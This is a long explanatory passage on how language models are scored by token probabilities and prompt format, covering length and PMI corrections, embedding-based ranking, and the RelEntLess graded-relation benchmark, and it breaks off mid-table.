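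Holtzman and colleagues tested whether different wordings of the same answer compete for probability by turning sentences around. After "The bar closed because", the log-probability was about −16 for "it was 3 AM" and −20 for "it was 3:30AM", although the two mean nearly the same. When they put the time first and scored "the bar closed", the log-probability was about −12 for both times, which shows that scoring a fixed span removes the competition. The effect on accuracy was less clear. Across all the questions, turning the sentences around raised the smallest GPT-2 model's accuracy from 61.0% to 63.2% but lowered the largest GPT-3 model's from 85.2% to 83.6%. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that the reversed sentences were less natural.

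The obvious remedy is to add up the probabilities of all of an entity's names. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that this requires a complete list of equivalent wordings, which is rarely available. Named entities are easier than most cases, since Wikidata lists alternative names. But addition counts some probability twice when one name is the beginning of another. The probability of "Manchester United" as a continuation, for example, already includes the probability of "Manchester United FC".

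Wiegreffe and colleagues also worked out that competition between wordings cannot change the chosen answer if the probability left for all other wordings is smaller than the gap between the top two answers. For example, if "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.10 remains. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for that answer would be 0.45, still below 0.55.

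This guarantee applies to choosing between answers to one question, but not to ranking pairs by the probability of "Yes". Suppose a model gives one pair 0.55 for "Yes" and 0.01 for "yes", and gives another pair 0.50 for "Yes" and 0.08 for "yes". The first pair ranks higher if only "Yes" counts, but the second ranks higher, by 0.58 to 0.56, if both spellings count. A careful researcher adds up the probabilities of the common spellings of each reply before comparing pairs.

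### What the usual corrections can spoil

The most common way to correct for length is to divide the summed log-likelihood by the number of tokens. Some researchers divide by the number of characters instead. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) adjusts the strength of the correction with ℓ(b | x) / nᵅ, where n is the number of tokens. An α of 1 gives the average log-likelihood per token, and an α of 0 leaves the sum unchanged.

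Averaging over tokens can overcorrect for the length of names. After "Bandar Seri", the word "Begawan" is almost certain, so its tokens add very little surprisal but still count in full when the researcher divides by the number of tokens. A long, fixed name then looks more expected than a short one. Averaging also makes the score depend on how a model splits words, as *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) explains. If two models give the same name a log-likelihood of −12 but one splits it into two tokens and the other into four, the averages are −6 and −3. Dividing by the number of characters avoids this dependence on how words are split, but not the overcorrection for fixed names.

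The other common correction subtracts the answer's unconditional log-likelihood, meaning its log-likelihood without the information that should make it the right answer. The result is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI = log P(b | x) − log P(b).

Models' estimates of P(b) are unreliable without context, so Holtzman and colleagues kept a short piece of the prompt, usually its ending. For "Dell is a rival of HP", a researcher could take the log-likelihood of "HP" after "Dell is a rival of" and subtract its log-likelihood after "a rival of". The score then measures how much mentioning Dell raises the probability of "HP".

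Scores for rare names can be unreliable because they depend on a very small probability that the model may estimate badly. *An Analysis of Social Biases Present in BERT Variants Across Multiple Languages* (2022) describes an attempt to divide by unconditional probabilities in this way. The researchers gave up the method because the scores of rare words became so large that they dominated the results. Common names can instead score too low because, as Wiegreffe and colleagues note, PMI lowers the score of an answer that fits many questions. Microsoft competes with many companies, so "Microsoft" is already likely after "a rival of", and the correction lowers the score of each of its rivalries, including the strongest.

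Holtzman and colleagues compared the methods on 16 sets of questions. The table shows the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model on three of them.

| Test | Sum | Average per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

PMI did best on most sets, but each method did best on one of these three. Many of the wrong endings in HellaSwag are strange in themselves, and PMI subtracts the information that would reveal this. In ARC Easy, the right answer is often a stock phrase, so its high unconditional probability is a useful clue, and both corrections remove some of it. For graded relations, it is hard to say in advance whether a correction will help or hurt. Famous pairs may really be clearer rivals on average, and correcting for fame would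 then remove some of the signal along with the bias.

Corrections can also fix some errors while introducing others. The 2026 study of length bias tested models that process both images and text. Both corrections improved accuracy when the shorter option was right and reduced it when the longer one was. On average, accuracy rose only slightly or fell. The benefit of PMI also seems to depend on the model. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that it always helped when the prompt did not list the answer options, but generally hurt the strongest instruction-tuned models, which did best with the options listed.

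These choices affect comparisons between models as well. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) compares an English and a Spanish model trained on the same knowledge. On ARC Easy, the English model led by 5.3 points with summed log-likelihoods and by 4.4 with PMI. When the models wrote out their answers, the gap disappeared, at 33.1% against 33.2%. (With both scores that low, a real difference might not show.)

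Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, used two set-ups to rank six Norwegian models that differed only in their training data. One used fill-in-the-blank prompts, no correction for length, and accuracy. The other used lettered options, division by the number of characters, and the probability of the right answer. Kendall's tau, which like Spearman's ρ measures agreement from −1 to 1, was −0.6. With six models and no ties, this means that 12 of the 15 pairs of models were in opposite order in the two rankings. The model that came first in one ranking came last in the other. The prompts changed along with the scoring method, so the result does not show how much of the reversal came from scoring alone.

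### Scoring with embeddings

Jinno, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Cosine Similarity as Logits?*, avoid adding up token probabilities altogether. Their method, DEER, uses embeddings, which are the vectors a model computes while it processes text. To find the right answer for "deer" and the relation "hypernym" (a more general term, such as "mammal"), it works as follows:

1. The model processes eight example triples followed by the unfinished triple "(deer, hypernym,". DEER keeps the last internal vector, the one from which the model would normally predict the next token.
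2. For each candidate answer, the model processes the name, a short description and a prompt to express the name's meaning in one word. DEER again keeps the last vector.
3. DEER ranks the candidates by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the query's vector. For vectors u and v, this is u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which is 1 if they point in the same direction.

DEER represents each candidate as one vector, however many tokens its name contains. It is also much faster than BEAR, because the model processes each query and each candidate once instead of every combination of the two. With a small GPT-2 model, DEER took 16 minutes to process 93,003 queries and about 41,000 candidates. Jinno and colleagues estimate that BEAR would have taken about 330 days.

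Length bias was measured on 500 queries by correlating the number of tokens in the right answer with the rank each method gave it. The correlation was 0.484 for BEAR and 0.005 for DEER. Rank 1 is the best, so BEAR tended to rank long names too low, while DEER's ranks had practically no connection with length. The label on the paper's plot gives 0.609 for BEAR, which would make the bias larger. This conclusion assumes that questions with long answers are no harder than others. DEER's near-zero correlation on the same questions supports that assumption, but not conclusively, because DEER's prompts included descriptions of the candidates and BEAR's did not, and the descriptions may have helped most with long, unfamiliar names.

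Jinno and colleagues also checked whether DEER agrees with LAMA's scoring. On single-token answers, the correlation between the logarithms of the two methods' ranks rose with model size, from 0.496 for OPT with 125 million parameters to 0.804 for OPT with 6.7 billion. The correlation was 0.775 and 0.900 on two other collections of facts, and 0.719 with a Llama 3 model.

Some of this agreement comes from the design, because both methods used the same query vector and LAMA's scoring also compares that vector with one for each candidate, taken from the model's output layer. Two rankings can also correlate highly and still differ at the top. The largest OPT model put the right answer first for 22% of queries with LAMA's scoring and for only 9% with DEER. The comparison also doesn't cover the long names that DEER is supposed to handle better. BEAR can score those, and its agreement with DEER was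 lower, at 0.642 for the largest OPT model and between 0.090 and 0.361 on four relations from BEAR's own data.

DEER ranks the possible answers to one query. Ranking the pair Dell and HP against the pair UK and France would require comparing similarities from two different queries, and Jinno and colleagues did not test whether those similarities are comparable.

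## What happened when rivalry, alliance and influence were measured with both kinds of template?

RelEntLess, Ushio and colleagues' benchmark for graded relations, uses a list-completion template and a question-answer template on the same entity pairs. It covers five relations: "competitor or rival of", "friend or ally of", "influenced by", "known for" and "similar to". Switching templates reverses the order of two of the best models. This makes the comparison between templates useful even though the models date from 2023 or earlier and their scores are of little use for judging current systems.

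### How seven people ranked the pairs

Four undergraduates, a PhD student and two faculty members spent about 150 hours producing the rankings. For each relation, every annotator first proposed five clear examples, five pairs that satisfied the relation only to some extent, and five that fell just short of it but had a similar connection. Ushio and colleagues had 573 pairs after removing duplicates, and added some random pairs of popular Wikidata entities. Because of the near misses, a model can't do well just by separating related entities from unrelated ones.

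Each annotator then scored every pair from 1 to 5, looking up unfamiliar names where necessary. A 5 meant the pair was clearly an example and everyone should agree, a 3 meant the annotator couldn't decide, and a 1 meant the pair was clearly not an example. The scale measures how clearly two entities count as rivals, which is not quite the same as how fierce their rivalry is. Two supermarkets in mild but undisputed competition could get a 5 from everyone.

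In the last phase, the annotators went back to pairs whose highest and lowest scores were three points apart. Whoever had given the diverging score had to change it or justify it. They checked 310 scores for 255 pairs, and the average of the seven scores determined the final ranking.

The annotators still disagreed somewhat. *Dataset Card for "cardiffnlp/relentless"* (2023), published by Cardiff NLP, the researchers' group at Cardiff University, includes their individual scores. For "known for", Sean Connery and the film *Finding Forrester* got three 5s, two 4s and two 2s, an average of 3.86. The architect Le Corbusier and purism, an art movement, averaged 4.14 and placed higher in the final ranking, but two of the seven annotators gave Connery's pair the higher score.

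To estimate how well a person does on the task, Ushio and colleagues correlated each annotator's scores with the average of the other six. On the test pairs, these correlations average about 77 (all correlations in this section are Spearman correlations times 100). They call this figure an upper bound, but a model could exceed it by matching the group's average more closely than a typical annotator does. The figure is also higher because the annotators reconsidered their scores in the last phase, which raised agreement across the whole dataset from 71 to 78.

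The test sets contain 84 pairs for rivalry, 88 for alliance, 90 for influence, 89 for similarity and 105 for "known for". Each relation also has 18 to 20 validation pairs and five example pairs that go into the prompts.

### The two prompts

Here are the two templates for rivalry, with the UK and France as the tested pair. The five example pairs are Dell and HP, Sprite and 7 Up, Israel and Palestine, Liverpool FC and Manchester United, and Microsoft Teams and Slack.

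| Part of the prompt | List completion | Question-answer |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Complete the following list with examples of entities that are competitors or rivals | Answer the question by yes or no. |
| Examples | The five pairs, one per line | We know that [the five pairs] are examples of entities that are competitors or rivals. |
| Tested pair | [UK, France] | Are [UK, France] entities that are competitors or rivals as well? |
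| Reply | None | Yes |

The researchers put "Yes" at the end of the question prompt and calculate a perplexity from the model's probabilities, so the model doesn't choose between "yes" and "no".

They did not calculate it over the same text for every model, however:

| Models | Scored span in the list prompt | Scored span in the question prompt |
|---|---|---|
| T5, Flan-T5, Flan-UL2 | The names of the tested pair | "Yes" |
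| OPT, OPT-IML, GPT-3 | The whole prompt | The whole prompt, including "Yes" |

This difference matches a convention in Ushio's software for calculating perplexity. According to PyPI's *Language Model Perplexity (LM-PPL)*, the software uses the ordinary perplexity of a text for GPT-style models and the perplexity of the decoder's output for encoder-decoders such as T5. Each measure is reasonable for its type of model, but the result is that Flan-T5's question score depends on one word, while OPT's depends on the whole prompt, most of which is the same for every pair.

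### The order of the models reverses

The table shows each model's average correlation with the human rankings across the five relations. Flan-UL2 is an instruction-tuned encoder-decoder like Flan-T5 XXL, but it has 20 billion parameters instead of 11 billion.

| Model | Instruction-tuned | List completion | Question-answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 XXL | Yes | 44.8 | 62.0 |
| Flan-UL2 | Yes | 45.4 | 60.2 |
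| OPT 13B | No | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| GPT-3 | No | 59.0 | 49.6 |
| OPT-IML 30B | Yes | 54.6 | 43.6 |
| T5 XL | No | 36.8 | 1.0 |

OPT 13B is 13.8 points ahead of Flan-T5 XXL with the list template but 12.2 points behind with the question template. If a researcher had used only one template, that choice would have determined which model seemed much better at capturing graded relations. T5 XL seems to have no information about these relations when tested with questions, but it agrees moderately with people when tested with lists.

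With each model's better template, Flan-T5 XXL leads with 62.0, followed by Flan-UL2 with 60.2, GPT-3 with 59.0 and OPT 13B with 58.6. Averaged over the two templates, GPT-3 scores 54.3, OPT 13B 54.2, Flan-T5 XXL 53.4 and Flan-UL2 52.8. These four models are too close to name a winner, even before considering margins of error. The large gaps appear only when all the models use the same template.

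These averages come from the paper Ushio and colleagues published in March 2024. The first version, from May 2023, had lower scores for most of these models but the same reversal. In that version, OPT 13B led Flan-T5 XXL by 12.5 points with lists and trailed it by 17.4 with questions.

A software error may partly explain the changed scores. In June 2023, Cardiff NLP (2023) recorded a fix for an error that padding tokens had caused in the calculation. These tokens are filler that makes texts equal in length so a model can process them together. But GPT-3's averages also rose by five or six points, and it ran on OpenAI's servers, where this error presumably didn't occur. Something else must have changed too, possibly the test sets, which lost three to five pairs per relation between the first version and the current dataset.

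### Rivalry, alliance and influence one by one

An average over five relations can hide large differences between them. The next table gives the correlations for each relation. They come from the first version of the paper, so they don't average to the numbers above.

| Relation | Flan-UL2, list | Flan-UL2, question | OPT 13B, list | OPT 13B, question | GPT-3, list | GPT-3, question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
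| Rival of | 57.0 | 78.8 | 59.9 | 48.9 | 64.0 | 54.6 |
| Ally of | 28.3 | 58.7 | 44.5 | 42.6 | 43.1 | 39.2 |
| Influenced by | 35.0 | 37.3 | 49.4 | 36.0 | 53.1 | 44.9 |
| Known for | 37.1 | 54.1 | 59.0 | 37.6 | 54.4 | 45.3 |
| Similar to | 41.1 | 54.9 | 55.2 | 37.6 | 48.4 | 37.7 |

Rivalry produced the best results. With questions, Flan-UL2 scored 78.8 and Flan-T5 XXL 79.2, slightly above the 77.4 for a typical annotator, while OPT 13B scored 30 points lower. With lists, the three models scored about the same, at 57.0, 58.0 and 59.9 respectively.

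Rivalry may suit the question template partly because of how people produced the ranking. Annotators judged how clearly each pair was an example of the relation, which is very close to the task in the question template. The list template is more like the first phase of the annotation, when people had to come up with pairs. People may not think of a pair even if it is an excellent example of rivalry, and the final ranking doesn't take into account whether they would.

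Results from a single template can be misleading, as the alliance scores show. With the list template, OPT with 125 million parameters scored 37.5 and Flan-UL2, which is 160 times as large, scored only 28.3. With questions, the small model scored 33.5 and Flan-UL2 58.7. For OPT 13B and GPT-3, the template changed the alliance score by only 1.9 and 3.9 points, less than for any other relation. The template's effect on alliance therefore depended on the model, ranging from almost nothing to 30 points.

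Influence was also the hardest relation for people, with an agreement of 71.5. Here, changing the template did not reverse the models' order. OPT 13B scored higher than Flan-T5 XXL with both lists (49.4 to 43.2) and questions (36.0 to 34.7). In the published version of the paper, Flan-T5 XXL and Flan-UL2 both did slightly better with lists than with questions, but in the first version Flan-UL2 did slightly better with questions. A difference that changes direction between versions is too small to interpret, but both models clearly lack the large advantage with questions that they have on rivalry and alliance.

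One possible reason is that influence has a direction. A close association between two names is good evidence that they are rivals or allies, so a model can answer "Yes" based on that association without identifying the exact relation. For influence, the model must also determine which of the two came first, and only the example pairs show the direction. GPT-3 got the highest influence score overall, 53.1 with the list template. It may have inferred the order from the examples more reliably, but that score still leaves room for many errors.

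### Does instruction tuning explain the difference?

Ushio and colleagues did not find it surprising that the Flan models do better with questions, because their instruction tuning included prompts of a similar kind. This is plausible, and RelEntLess contains two comparisons that can test it. T5 and Flan-T5 have the same architecture and the same scored spans, but only Flan-T5 has the additional training. The same is true of OPT and OPT-IML. These are the averages from the first version, which covers more models:

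| Model | List completion | Question-answer | Effect of switching to questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 XXL | 11.3 | −1.9 | −13 |
| Flan-T5 XXL | 41.1 | 57.9 | +17 |
| OPT 30B | 52.2 | 42.4 | −10 |
| OPT-IML 30B | 50.4 | 37.0 | −13 |

The T5 pair supports the explanation. Instruction tuning raised the model's question score from about zero to the highest in the table. The tuning helped with questions much more consistently than with lists, which suggests that it did not simply make the model better at everything. The list score also rose for this pair, but at the next smaller size, XL, it fell from 32.7 to 26.4 while the question score rose from 12.4 to about 51.

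The OPT models seem to contradict this. OPT-IML is also instruction-tuned, yet the list template has a larger advantage with it than with OPT. The same is true of a second tuned version, OPT-IML-Max, and of both tuned versions at the smaller size of 1.3 billion parameters.

The spans of text that Ushio and colleagues scored may help reconcile the two results. This is an inference from their published method. They state which spans they used but did not test whether the choice affected the results.

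Suppose instruction tuning made OPT-IML so much better at recognizing rivals that "Yes" became ten times as probable for Dell's real competitors as for other companies. This would change the total surprisal of the prompt by only 2.3 nats. One unusual name can easily add more than that, so the improvement would hardly show in the perplexity of the whole text. For Flan-T5, the same improvement would directly determine the ranking, because "Yes" is the only word scored.

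OPT-IML is therefore a weak counterexample, because the experiment gave it little chance to benefit from a question. But the scored span can't be the whole explanation, since the researchers also scored T5 on "Yes" alone and it failed almost completely. T5 may rarely begin a reply with "Yes", in which case its ranking depends on small differences between very low probabilities. Most plausibly, the Flan models needed both training that made their "Yes" informative and a score that isolated it.

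Model size also seems to matter. The smallest Flan-T5, with 60 million parameters, scored 19.6 with lists and 11.0 with questions. The Flan-T5 models with 220 million parameters or more did better with questions. The smallest model was instruction-tuned too, so the tuning did not guarantee that questions would work.

The obvious missing experiment is to score OPT and OPT-IML on "Yes" alone. If OPT-IML did much better than OPT with the question-answer template, this would support Ushio and colleagues' explanation. If both still did badly, the cause would more likely be something particular to the Flan models. The experiment would require no new data, because Cardiff NLP has put the scripts for both templates and the results online.

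### What OPT's two scores have in common

Because of which spans are scored, OPT 13B's score with either template mainly measures how predictable the names are after the same five examples. Its drop from 58.6 to 49.8 therefore should not be read simply as the difference between continuing a list and answering a question.

The list is probably better for that measurement. The tested pair follows the example pairs, each on its own line in the same format, so a model that has recognised the pattern can use it to predict the names. In the question prompt, the names come in the middle of a sentence that could have asked about anything. The prompts also have different numbers of fixed tokens, which changes the effect of long names on perplexity, as the invented example with 60 shared tokens showed.

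For the Flan models, switching from lists to questions changes the scored words from the names to "Yes". Their gain of 15 to 17 points therefore combines the effect of the wording with the effect of removing the names from the score. The list score depends on the probability the model assigns to names such as "Wickes" or "Extinction Rebellion", whereas in the question format these names are part of the input and only the probability of "Yes" is scored.

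The reversal between OPT 13B and Flan-T5 XXL is real, but it comes from comparing two complete procedures. We can't attribute all of it to the difference between a list and a question, because no model in the benchmark was tested with different templates and the same scored words.

### Questions that are not quite English

The descriptions of the relations cause another problem that follows from the published prompts, and again the paper does not examine it. The rivalry question, "Are [UK, France] entities that are competitors or rivals as well?", is clumsy but grammatical. The influence question is ungrammatical, as the example of Plato and Socrates showed, and so is the question for "known for".

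Bad grammar would explain why the Flan models gain so little from questions about influence. But the "known for" question is ungrammatical too, and Flan-UL2 still scored 17 points higher on that relation with questions than with lists. Perhaps the model can guess the meaning of "Are [Cadbury, chocolate] what entities are known for as well?" because chocolate is so obviously what Cadbury is known for. The influence question is harder to interpret, since either member of a pair could have influenced the other.

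It isn't certain which wording the models received. Cardiff NLP gives the description for "known for" as "examples of what entities are known for", while the first version of the paper leaves out "examples of". With the longer description, the question prompt would refer to "examples of examples". Using a single badly worded template for each relation can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the relation and how much from the wording. Asking "Did Asus influence Acer?" would be a simple way to test how much the grammar matters.

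### Results with fewer examples

To see how much the five example pairs contributed, Ushio and colleagues repeated the test with three pairs, one pair and none. With three or one, they drew the pairs at random three times, because the choice can affect the result. With none, the question prompt was "Are [UK, France] entities that are competitors or rivals?", followed by "Yes".

With questions, Flan-UL2 averaged 62.5 without any examples and 60.2 when the prompt included all five examples. The higher score was slightly above Flan-T5 XXL's best result. In the first version, Flan-T5 XXL lost less than three points without the examples, falling from 57.9 to 55.2. The description of the relation was apparently enough to define "Yes" for these models. The result also rules out one explanation of the reversal, that the Flan models did well because they are better at using examples in a question.

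Lists depend much more on examples. In the first version, Flan-T5 XXL did poorly with a list that had only a heading, and going from no examples to five helped OPT 13B more than the other two models in the comparison. This makes sense because a list without examples doesn't show what an entry looks like. The next item could be a person, a company, or a whole sentence. Five examples show that it should be two names in brackets, so the probabilities of the names depend less on the format and more on whether the pair belongs in the list.

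In the first version, OPT 13B did better than GPT-3 on the question template with no examples, but GPT-3 led by 44.3 to 40.5 with five. In the published version, the two are nearly level with five examples, at 49.6 and 49.8. A comparison of models can therefore depend on the number of examples as well as the template, even when the models are of the same general type and are scored on the same span.

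### Where the models went wrong

The average correlations don't show which pairs a model misjudged, so Ushio and colleagues looked for the worst errors, pairs that a model ranked in the top 30% and people ranked in the bottom 30%, or the reverse. In the first version, they examined the validation pairs using each model's better template, the question template for Flan-T5 XXL and the list template for OPT 13B and GPT-3.

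All three models ranked Rihanna and Stevie Wonder far too high for influence. The researchers suspect that the pair resembled one of the examples, Messi and Maradona. In both pairs, the two people are famous in the same field and only the first is a current celebrity. If this is right, the models copied a superficial pattern from the example instead of the relation. All three also ranked vapes and cigarettes far too low, although the pair is a clear case of one product influencing another. These errors occurred with both templates, so switching templates would not have corrected them.

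OPT and GPT-3, but not Flan-T5 XXL, put two pairs of British competitors near the bottom for rivalry: Wickes and Screwfix, which sell building supplies and tools, and EE and Three, which run mobile networks. Ushio and colleagues suggest that the models lacked knowledge of the British market. This may be true, but the scores for OPT and GPT-3 also included the names. "Wickes" and "Screwfix" are unusual names outside Britain, which may have raised the perplexity of the prompt. Flan-T5's score avoids this direct penalty. Scoring only the word "Yes" for OPT would help to decide between the two explanations.

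Some mistakes are probably due to old training data. OPT ranked Microsoft and OpenAI near the bottom for alliance, and GPT-3 ranked Liz Truss and Margaret Thatcher near the bottom for influence. OpenAI and Truss had become prominent only recently, so the training data contained little or nothing about the connections people had in mind, and no template can supply missing information.

OPT and GPT-3 also ranked Darth Vader and Obi-Wan Kenobi among the clearest allies, although the two characters are enemies for most of *Star Wars*. Their names often occur together, which makes the second easy to predict after the first. A list score based on names will therefore tend to be high for such pairs, whatever the heading. This matters less for rivalry, because names that often occur together are frequently those of rivals. That may partly explain why every model in the table above did better on rivalry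 than on alliance.

### Combining models and templates

Ushio and colleagues built an ensemble by combining the outputs of models that used different templates into one ranking. It averaged 66.4, which is 4.4 points above the best single model in the main comparison and about 11 below the human figure.

How much this helps depends on how far the errors differ. Suppose two rankings have correlations r₁ and r₂ with the human ranking and a correlation c with each other. The average of their ranks then has a correlation with the human ranking of about

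(r₁ + r₂) / √(2 + 2c).

Averaged over the five relations, Flan-T5 XXL scored 0.620 with questions and OPT 13B scored 0.586 with lists. If the two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, averaging them would give about 0.62, no improvement on Flan-T5 alone. With a correlation of 0.6, the result would be about 0.67. This is only an illustration, because the formula treats the average over five relations like a single ranking. Still, the ensemble's improvement suggests that the models, with their different templates, misplace different pairs to a considerable extent.

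The variety behind the improvement could come from the models or from the templates. Two models with the same template may also make different mistakes, since they learned from different text. Separating the two sources would require comparing this ensemble with one that uses the same models and a single template, and with one that uses a single model and both templates. The shared errors over Rihanna and vapes would remain in any of these ensembles.

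### Asking ChatGPT and GPT-4 to sort the list

Without token probabilities from ChatGPT and GPT-4, the researchers had these models sort the whole list of test pairs in one reply. The first version of the paper gives the correlations and the share of pairs that each model returned:

| Relation | ChatGPT | Pairs returned | GPT-4 | Pairs returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival of | 18.2 | 38.2% | 53.9 | 97.8% |
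| Ally of | 21.7 | 83.7% | 42.0 | 75.0% |
| Influenced by | 27.2 | 76.3% | 35.9 | 96.8% |
| Known for | 16.2 | 63.9% | 59.3 | 96.3% |
| Similar to | 19.4 | 81.7% | 64.3 | 92.5% |

GPT-4 averaged 51.1, slightly below the 52.6 that GPT-3 reached with lists, although GPT-4 was by far the more capable model. Ushio and colleagues suggest that the prompt was confusing or that ranking around 100 pairs at once was too hard for the models of the time. The pairs GPT-4 left out explain only part of its low average. Its lowest score was on influence, where it returned almost all the pairs, and it got the highest score of any model on similarity, where it left out 7.5% of them.

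ChatGPT's results are harder to use. In the published version, it returned none of the pairs for rivalry, so the researchers had added every pair in the ranking themselves. The resulting correlation does not measure ChatGPT's information about rivals. The published paper also gives ChatGPT's alliance score as 32.5 in one table and 42.5 in another. Only 42.5 fits the stated average, so 32.5 is presumably a misprint.

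A model that sorts a list can compare the pairs directly, which neither of the other templates allows, but it also has to keep track of about 90 pairs while writing. GPT-4's position below GPT-3 therefore isn't evidence that GPT-4 had less information about graded relations. Similarly, T5 XL's result of 1.0 with questions doesn't show that T5 XL had no such information.

No one appears to have published RelEntLess results for newer models, so it is not known whether the preference for one template persists in models trained far more on both questions and lists. The pairs and scripts are public, so this would be easy to test on any model whose token probabilities are available. But the human scores have been online since 2023, and a newer model may have seen them during training. A new set of pairs would be safer, because a high correlation on the existing ones could partly reflect memorization.

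## Do questions and statements give different results on other kinds of knowledge?

RelEntLess changed the scored words along with the wording, so its results can't isolate the effect of asking a question. Newer studies of facts, school science and common sense cover many more models, and some change fewer things at once. Their results seem to conflict, partly because researchers use the word "cloze" for different things. Multiple-choice questions give scores more than 30 points higher than "cloze" prompts on one test and more than 30 points lower on another.

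### What "cloze" means in these studies

For Petroni and colleagues, a cloze prompt was a statement with a blank. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, and Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing language models, also use the word for prompts that contain a complete question. They leave out the list of answer options and compare how probable each option is as a reply. Here are the formats for a question adapted from one of Gu and colleagues' examples:

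| Format | Text before the scored words | Scored words |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | What is most of Earth's core made of? A. basalt B. iron C. magma D. quartz | "B" |
| Answer text | The same question, without the list | "iron" |
| Statement | Most of Earth's core is made of | "iron", or the whole sentence |

Both papers call the second format cloze, although it keeps the question. Comparing letters with answer text therefore shows the effect of removing the options, but little about how questions and statements differ. Comparing letters with statements shows the combined effect of removing the options and the question. Only a comparison of the last two rows isolates the effect of the question.

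### Prompted answers improve faster than statement scores

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, compared answer letters with statements. They tested 95 left-to-right models, with about 0.1 to 104 billion parameters, on 88,910 multiple-choice questions from ten collections. Another language model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote one statement per option. For example, "What type of water formation is formed by clouds?" became "The type of water formation formed by clouds is …", completed with each option. In a sample of 900 items, two language models judged that 99% of the statements kept the original meaning.

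Each model then has two accuracies:

- Accuracy on prompt execution (APX) is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in writing after processing the question and its options.
- Accuracy on perplexity score (APS) is the share of questions for which the correct statement has the lowest perplexity. The model processes each statement separately.

APS rose slowly with model size and then levelled off, following almost the same curve in base and instruction-tuned models. APX rose steeply. Small models often did worse when prompted than when scored on statements, while large models did much better. Bondielli and colleagues call the size at which APX overtakes APS the prompting break-even point. Tuned models reached it at a smaller size than base models, although APX grew at about the same rate in both groups.

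The model size at which prompting overtook statements also depended on the questions. It was larger on SciQ, a collection of science questions, than on OpenBookQA, because statements already gave 65% to 85% accuracy on SciQ.

Bondielli and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning mostly improves how a model turns its probabilities into an answer, and changes the probabilities much less. This fits the comparison of T5 XL and Flan-T5 XL, where tuning raised the question score and lowered the list score. But some of the growth in APX comes from models following instructions better. The researchers marked a reply wrong if it gave more than one answer, for instance by repeating the list of options, so a small model could lose points even if it had stored the fact.

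Some of the flatness of APS may come from perplexity, because averaging over a whole sentence can hide strong preferences. Suppose two 20-token statements differ in one word, and the right word is about seven times as probable as the wrong one. The difference is 2 nats in total but only 0.1 nats per token, so the perplexities might be 8.0 and 8.8. Bondielli and colleagues found that the best two statements usually had nearly equal perplexities and describe the models' preferences as diffuse, but a clear preference can also produce a small gap.

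The difference between APX and APS could also arise because one is measured from written answers and the other from probabilities. To check, the researchers gave 51 of the models the question with all its options and scored each option's likelihood as a continuation. Accuracy rose with model size much as it did for written answers. The two slopes did not differ significantly (p = 0.58), and the two accuracies were moderately correlated (0.54). This doesn't prove that the slopes are equal, but the curve was very different from the flat one for statements.

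A model's probabilities can therefore improve as steeply as its written answers, as long as the prompt contains the question and the options. The control restored both at once, so it can't show which one matters.

### What happens when the options disappear

Lee and colleagues kept the question and hid the options. They tested 22 models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 24 billion parameters, and divided each answer's log-likelihood by its number of tokens. These are the average accuracies without examples:

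| Test | Letters | Answer text |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 89.1% | 62.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 73.5% | 43.9% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday concepts) | 69.4% | 39.7% |
| MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 60.3% | 78.0% |
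| WinoGrande (resolving an ambiguous reference) | 58.1% | 65.6% |

Many questions in the first five tests depend on the list of answer options. Without it, "Poison causes harm to which of the following?" makes little sense, and "none of the above" can't be a sensible answer. The last three tests involve continuing or completing a text, which is close to what the models learned in training. HellaSwag has four options, so 34.4% is not far above the 25% expected by chance.

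Gu and colleagues ran the same comparison on 15 base models, with five examples in every prompt. Here are four of them:

| Model | ARC-Challenge, letters | ARC-Challenge, answer text | HellaSwag, letters | HellaSwag, answer text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM2 1.6B | 50.6% | 47.3% | 52.4% | 70.3% |
| Falcon 7B | 27.2% | 49.7% | 27.7% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.3% | 57.1% | 63.8% | 81.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 93.7% | 69.0% | 89.1% | 89.5% |

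On ARC-Challenge, answer-text accuracy rises much more slowly than letter accuracy, as statement accuracy did for Bondielli and colleagues. But the answer-text prompts still contain the question, which suggests that the steep rise is due more to the list of options than to the question. This conclusion is tentative because the two studies used different models, examples and scoring.

Better scoring narrows the gap but doesn't close it. On OpenBookQA, Llama 3 70B got 47.0% with summed log-likelihoods, 69.0% with PMI, and 93.4% when it answered by choosing the letter of an option.

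The format that gives higher accuracy can also change as a model trains. Gu and colleagues tested OLMo-7B-0424 on MMLU at intervals during its training. Its letter accuracy stayed at chance until it had processed about 400 billion tokens, although its answer-text accuracy was already above chance. Letter accuracy then overtook answer-text accuracy, which levelled off. A researcher who had tested only letters early in training would have concluded that the model had learned nothing about these subjects.

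### How one example can reverse a result

Lee and colleagues also repeated their tests with one, two, five and ten examples, and some of the differences between formats turned out to depend on having none. Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen3 14B show this on ARC-Challenge:

| Model | Letters, no example | Answer text, no example | Letters, one example | Answer text, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 77.9% | 49.2% | 77.5% | 52.4% |
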